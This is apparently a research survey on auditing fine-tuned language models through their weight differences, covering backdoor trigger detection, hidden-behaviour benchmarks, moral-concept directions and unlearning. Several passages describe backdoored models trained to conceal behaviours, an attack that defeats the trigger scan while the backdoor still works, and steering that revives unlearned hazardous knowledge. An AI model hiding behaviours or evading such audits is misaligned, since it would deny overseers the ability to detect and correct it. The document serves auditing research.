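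To audit ordinary chat models, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through each of three models. A language model then labelled every direction based on its ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring conversations. Qwen 2.5 7B had 26 directions with "emoji" in the label, while Llama 3.1 8B had two and OLMo 7B had one. On 50 prompts that suited emoji, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The counts correctly identified Qwen as the most frequent emoji user but did not reflect the large difference between OLMo and Llama.

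These labels identify a subject but not the model's stance on it. In Llama, 67 directions had labels that mentioned refusal, but those labels don't show whether training made refusal more or less likely along each direction.

*AuditBench*, a collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, provides a harder test because its models also learned not to confess. According to the forum post *svd on weight differences for model auditing*, some learned their behaviour from documents that described it and others from chat transcripts that demonstrated it. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reduced every weight difference to its largest singular direction. In the document-trained models, this exposed the behaviour much better than earlier methods did. It barely beat the baseline in the transcript-trained models, so a model can have a behaviour that does not dominate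 ΔW.

### Models that describe weight changes

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own training. They first produced 4,760 fine-tuned models that each brought up a particular topic only when the prompt began with a secret code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of these models to answer "What topic were you trained on?" and tested it on the other 100.

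The adapter's answers averaged 4.76 on a five-point accuracy scale. The fine-tuned model's own answers scored 1.21 when it was asked directly, and guesses at the topic based on its answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter still scored 4.66 and 4.58 when the trigger was unfamiliar (an invisible space placed in the prompt). It also worked on adapters of higher rank and, less reliably, on full fine-tunes.

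This method runs the fine-tuned model, so it reads the weights through their effect on the model's answers. In the LessWrong discussion *learning to interpret weight differences in language models*, one of the researchers guessed that the adapter draws out the learned concept and then formats it correctly. How to cover rare triggers and behaviours remained an open question.

*LoRAcles* (De Schamphelaere, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to take another model's adapter weights as input and answer questions about them. The training sets contained up to 100,000 adapters, and the method achieved the best results so far on AuditBench. But the reader models tend to report changes that didn't happen, and they detect only the most salient of those that did. They could therefore miss the losing side of a conflict, which may be much less salient than the winning side.

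### Finding a trigger without running the suspect model

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered triggers without running the fine-tuned model at all. For each token k in the vocabulary, the method takes x(k), the input that the token typically gives a layer in the base model, and measures how strongly the weight change acts on it:

score(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

The vertical bars mean the length of the resulting vector. Khilar averaged this score over the input matrices in five early layers, separately for attention blocks and MLPs.

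Raw scores were nearly useless because tokens' scores were highly correlated (0.78) between two unrelated fine-tunes without backdoors. Khilar therefore expressed each score in standard deviations above the average for clean fine-tunes, and kept each token's highest result across the blocks. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the highest-scoring token out of about 50,000 belonged to the trigger phrase.

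None of the models had more than half a billion parameters, and an attacker who knew the method could defeat it. Khilar trained backdoored models with an added penalty on the trigger's score. The top-ranked token then did not match the trigger in any of these models, but the backdoor still worked every time.

In weight arithmetic, a researcher fine-tunes one copy of a model to show a trait and another to show its opposite, then subtracts the second set of weights from the first. Adding this difference to another model's weights should strengthen the trait, and subtracting it should weaken it. The researcher can also measure the cosine similarity between this difference and an unknown ΔW to see whether the training that produced ΔW taught something similar. As Khilar points out, a researcher using such methods needs to know which behaviour to look for, whereas one searching for a backdoor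 has to find the condition that triggers the behaviour.

### Two large changes and a small net effect

Suppose fine-tuning changes how much a model favours long-term benefit over short-term gain. Let w be the direction in the residual stream that raises "long-term" over "short-term". For one singular term of ΔW, the direct effect on this readout is:

contribution = σ × (w · u) × (v · input)

In this invented example, training changes only the output matrices of one layer's attention block and MLP. Each weight difference has one term, and both output vectors u point exactly along w. Attention's term has size 4 and the MLP's has size 6. The last column is the change from the base model:

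| Prompts | Attention's v · input | Attention's change | MLP's v · input | MLP's change | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.5 | −2 | +0.5 | +3 | +1 |
| MLP neurons silent | −0.5 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Attention's input reversed | +0.5 | +2 | +0.5 | +3 | +5 |

In tests on ordinary prompts, fine-tuning moves the model only 1 point toward long-term thinking. On prompts where the relevant MLP neurons stay silent, the same weight changes move it 2 points toward short-term gain. If the base model scored +1.5 on both kinds of prompts, the fine-tuned model scores +2.5 on the first and −0.5 on the second, where its preference is reversed. An auditor who has only the weights sees two large changes along the same value direction and might conclude that training strongly promoted long-term thinking.

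Whether a singular vector promotes or suppresses a behaviour depends on the input. The sign of u alone is arbitrary, because replacing u and v with −u and −v leaves the matrix unchanged. The third row shows that changing the input can switch a component from opposing a behaviour to supporting it, without further training.

The methods above would hide this conflict in different ways:

- **Activation steering.** Zhong and Raghunathan also use their directions for steering, which removes the part of the stream along u before the next layer reads it. By then the −2 and +3 have merged, so this step removes both.
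- **Trigger scores.** Khilar's score is a length, so it is never negative. Keeping the highest result also discards every weaker block.
- **Largest direction only.** Reducing each matrix to one direction keeps both changes in this example, because they are in different matrices. If they were two terms of a single matrix, the smaller one would disappear.
- **Weight arithmetic.** One cosine similarity for the whole model adds up the agreement and disagreement of all its components, so a positive part and a negative part can cancel. Calculating it separately for each block would help, although agreement between weights still doesn't guarantee the same effect on behaviour.

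None of the tests above sets two known changes against each other. Each of Goel and colleagues' hidden-behaviour fine-tunes teaches only one topic. Khilar's models come a little closer, because they learned to agree with users' wrong answers after the trigger phrase and to answer correctly after similar phrases. But the two behaviours occur on different prompts, and Khilar didn't measure whether components pushed in opposite directions. The AuditBench models learned both a behaviour and a reluctance to admit it, but these are measured with different readouts.

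To test a weight-reading method directly, a researcher could train one adapter on attention matrices to weaken a value and another on MLP matrices to strengthen it, then install both. The four-condition test would confirm that the adapters still counteract each other when combined. The method would pass if it found both changes, gave their signs on specified prompts, and didn't report a conflict in control models whose adapters push the same way.

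### The size of a change is a poor guide to its influence

In one backdoored model, the direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it ranked twelfth by size in layer 4's attention matrix. An auditor who looked at only the ten largest changes there would have missed it. A large change can also have no effect on a readout, because its contribution is zero whenever w · u or v · input is zero.

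Khilar tested this by resetting all the scanned weights to their base values. The backdoor still worked on 97% of prompts with the trigger, so the scan had found a trace of the training but not the weights the behaviour depended on. In another model, the scan still ranked the trigger first after further training on clean data had destroyed the backdoor, which shows that a trace can remain in the weights after the behaviour is gone.

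Blackwell's blog post *The Internal–Output Decorrelation* reports that in 12 LoRA experiments on models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, the size of a model's internal change didn't predict how much its answers changed. At 70 billion parameters, larger internal changes went with smaller output changes (a rank correlation of −0.80). But the experiments covered four datasets at three model sizes, so that correlation appears to rest on four points. With four points, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, a third of the time.

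### Holding a moral concept and using it

A direction found in a model's weights can encode a moral concept, but the model may not use it when making judgements. Konrad and colleagues distinguished encoding from use in Gemma-3-4B. They described 100 moral dilemmas from two fictional series, giving a sympathetic and a condemning version of the same events. They then measured the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No" when the model judged the action.

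A simple classifier could distinguish the two framings in 92% of cases using the base model's activations, and in 97% using the instruction-tuned model's. But the sympathetic framing raised the readout by only 0.04 logits in the base model, compared with 12.18 in the tuned one.

The 8.4-fold figure compares the cosine similarity between the framing direction and the "Yes" minus "No" direction at layer 25, which was 0.31 in the tuned model and 0.04 in the base model. The ratio is large partly because the base value is close to zero. In the tuned model, unrelated word pairs such as "cat" and "dog" reached 0.03 to 0.05, so the base model's alignment is hard to distinguish from noise.

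Alignment also does not measure the strength of the behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B reached a similar peak of 0.25, but its judgement shifted by only 3.60 logits, less than a third of Gemma's 12.18.

Konrad and colleagues also swapped the attention and MLP outputs separately between the two framings at layer 20 of the tuned model. The attention output recovered 13.5% of the gap in each direction, and the MLP output recovered 2.6% in one and 22.3% in the other. All four figures are positive, so attention and the MLP didn't counteract each other in this layer. This is direct evidence about a single layer and a moral judgement, but it doesn't show what training changed in either block.

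They did find opposition among attention heads. They scored each head by whether its response to the framing pointed toward "Yes" or "No", then replaced the outputs of selected heads with their averages over the dataset:

| Heads replaced | Effect of sympathetic framing |
|---|---|
| None | 12.18 |
| Ten strongest supporters | 5.04 |
| Ten strongest opponents | 14.65 |
| Both sets | 7.51 |
| Ten random heads, average of ten draws | 12.41 |

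Removing the supporters lowered the effect by 7.14 and removing the opponents raised it by 2.47, which gives a cancellation ratio of 0.35 for these two sets. The result for the opponents is less certain because it lies 2.4 standard deviations from the random average, compared with 7.8 for the supporters. The strongest supporter is in layer 23 and the strongest opponent is in layer 24, so this is mainly evidence of opposition across layers. The analysis covered only the tuned model's heads, so the base model may already have had the same opponents.

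The overall effect also changed sign for 17 of the 100 dilemmas, where the sympathetic version made the tuned model less likely to say "Yes". In 15 of those, a wrongdoer narrated the sympathetic version. Anyone reporting the average of +12.18 should therefore describe the inputs that produced it.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models. For each of five moral concerns from a theory in psychology (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity), they derived a direction from short scenarios and tested it on Reddit posts that people had labelled. All five directions separated the relevant posts from the others in all seven base models, so the moral concepts were present before instruction tuning.

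Tuning then made care easier to distinguish in Llama 3.1 8B and sanctity easier in Mistral 7B, but it made all five harder to distinguish in Qwen 2.5 7B.

Yu and colleagues also added these directions to the residual stream while models filled in a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral concern, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to the strength of the added vector, so at least 33 of the 35 combinations from base models responded. This is compatible with the result for base Gemma, because adding a vector tests whether a model can respond to a direction, while the framing experiment tests whether its ordinary judgement depends on that direction. The studies also used different models and tasks.

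Instruction tuning also changed how strongly the models responded to a push along the same moral direction. The effect rose from 0.41 to 1.42 in Llama 3.1 8B and fell by a factor of two to four in the Qwen models. Reading values from weights therefore requires knowing how later parts of the model respond to a direction, as well as whether the direction exists. All these pushes acted on the whole residual stream, so they don't show which blocks opposed each other.

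### Does the losing side matter?

In the example with attention at −2 and the MLP at +3, the fine-tuned model favours long-term benefit on ordinary prompts. If further training shrank the MLP's change by more than a third and left attention's change intact, the net change would favour short-term gain instead. Research on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget something, gives some reason to take this possibility seriously.

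*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk, Lubana et al., 2023) found that fine-tuning rarely changed a model's underlying capabilities. It usually added what the paper calls a wrapper, a small transformation on top of a capability that made the capability seem altered or lost. The model began using the old capability again after only a few steps of fine-tuning on a task where it was useful. The paper warns that developers could accidentally remove a safety wrapper while training for something else. The tasks were synthetic, so it is uncertain how quickly a moral tendency would return in a large chat model.

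Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, looked for the place where training had suppressed knowledge. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat and OLMo 7B to forget ten well-known concepts each, then restored parts of the original model over windows of five layers. Their measure of recovery was:

recovery = 1 − (restored model's distance from the original) ÷ (unlearned model's distance from the original)

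The distance is the average squared difference between logits over the next 30 tokens.

| Restored from the original model | Recovery |
|---|---|
| MLP output vectors (weights) | Below 0.001 |
| Attention outputs, middle or deep layers | Above 0.3 to 0.4 |
| MLP neuron activations, last layers | 0.8 or more |
| Attention outputs and neuron activations together | Peak above 0.9 |

Unlearning had changed how strongly the model activated the output vectors but had hardly changed what they store, so restoring the vectors did almost nothing. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern for toxicity, where nearly all of the reduction came from changed activations.

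As with other activation swaps, the last-layer result doesn't show which weights are responsible. Hong and colleagues found that restoring attention also helped restore the late MLP activations.

Both kinds of activation moved the model back toward the original, so the attention and MLP changes had suppressed the knowledge together. The results therefore show that a capability can remain available while contributing very little to the answer, not that one block outweighed the other. An outweighed component still contributes to the answer, but another component's opposing contribution is larger.

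Later studies recovered suppressed behaviour in other ways. Zhong and Raghunathan steered a model that had unlearned hazardous knowledge and recovered 77% of its original score on biology questions and 39% on cybersecurity questions, with little effect on general knowledge. In another model, combining steering with a short prompt prefix raised the success rate of harmful requests from 9.6% to 82%. Steering was least effective on a third model, which had been trained to forget Harry Potter.

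Finding a change in the weights didn't predict how easily it could be reversed. For the Harry Potter model, 91% of answers about the forgotten topic were flagged, compared with 36% for the model whose hazardous knowledge largely returned.

*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that current unlearning methods mostly either leave the knowledge recoverable or damage the model's general performance. In a related result for hidden behaviours, *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that amplifying the logit differences between a fine-tuned model and a reference brought out relevant words that the fine-tuned model would almost never have chosen.

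In these studies, only Jain and colleagues revived the behaviour through further training. Testing whether the losing side of a conflict predicts fragility would require fine-tuning models A and B from the earlier example, or real models like them, on unrelated data for a few steps. Both start with the same net score, but only A has an opposing component. If A's behaviour reverses more often than B's over many training runs, the losing side does predict fragility. Until someone runs that test, an auditor should treat a large losing side as a reason for further checks but not assume it will take over.

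### Weights or behaviour

Reading weights can be useful because no set of prompts covers everything a model may encounter, while the weights contain the effects of training whether or not a test prompt brings them out. Goel and colleagues' 20 ordinary questions revealed almost nothing about the hidden topics. When the same questions included the secret code, they revealed the topics about as well as the adapter did, but an auditor usually doesn't know which input to try.

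The opposing view is that only behaviour over many inputs can establish what a model values. The working definition of values here is stable tendencies in a model's answers, so a weight change that never affects an answer doesn't change the model's values. Base Gemma's unused moral framing and the trace of a backdoor that no longer works are good examples. A description of ΔW that treated either as a current tendency would be wrong.

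A model's weights and a prompt together determine its output probabilities, so in principle the weights contain the answer to both sides' questions, but every method above discards some of that information. Some methods also depend on prompts more than they might appear to. Zhong and Raghunathan's audits can find only behaviours that occur during the audit conversations, and interpreting the directions that a method reports still requires text. Khilar reviews proofs that an attacker who constructs certain networks' weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient auditor.

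The behavioural position is stronger on what a model values now, because we can't determine even the sign of a contribution from the weights without inputs. But we can't distinguish model A from model B by behaviour alone. To do that, we have to intervene inside the model, and weight readings can help us decide where to intervene and which prompts to try.

### What an auditor should report

An audit should give each component's signed contribution on named groups of prompts, measured with the four-condition test, alongside the net score. Weight patching can then help show whether the component's own weights are the source. An entry for the long-term readout might look like this, with invented figures and 200 prompts in each group:

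| Prompts | Attention's change | MLP's change | Net change | Dominant side | Size of losing side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | −2.0 | +3.1 | +1.1 | MLP | 2.0 |
| Public policy | −1.8 | +1.9 | +0.1 | Neither clearly | About 1.8 |
| Software planning | −2.1 | +0.1 | −2.0 | Attention | 0.1 |

The table shows substantial changes in two of the three groups, in opposite directions. A single average over all 600 prompts would be −0.27, which could lead a reader to think training had barely changed the model. In the public policy group, two large changes nearly cancel, so a small shift in either could decide the answer.

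The auditor should report a 95% interval for each figure and state how the prompts were chosen. Others can then check a specific claim such as "the MLP dominates on personal finance questions." These results don't support the broader claim that the model values long-term benefit, because the same model moves the other way on software planning.

The auditor should report the smaller of the opposing contributions in logits as well as the cancellation ratio. A ratio of 0.65 could come from contributions of −2.0 and +3.1 or of −0.02 and +0.031, and only the first pair is likely to matter. The auditor should also report the readout with the dominant change removed, since later components may compensate for the removal.

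Changes found only in the weights belong in a separate list, with the prompts used to test each one. If no prompt activated a change, the auditor should report its effect on behaviour as unknown.
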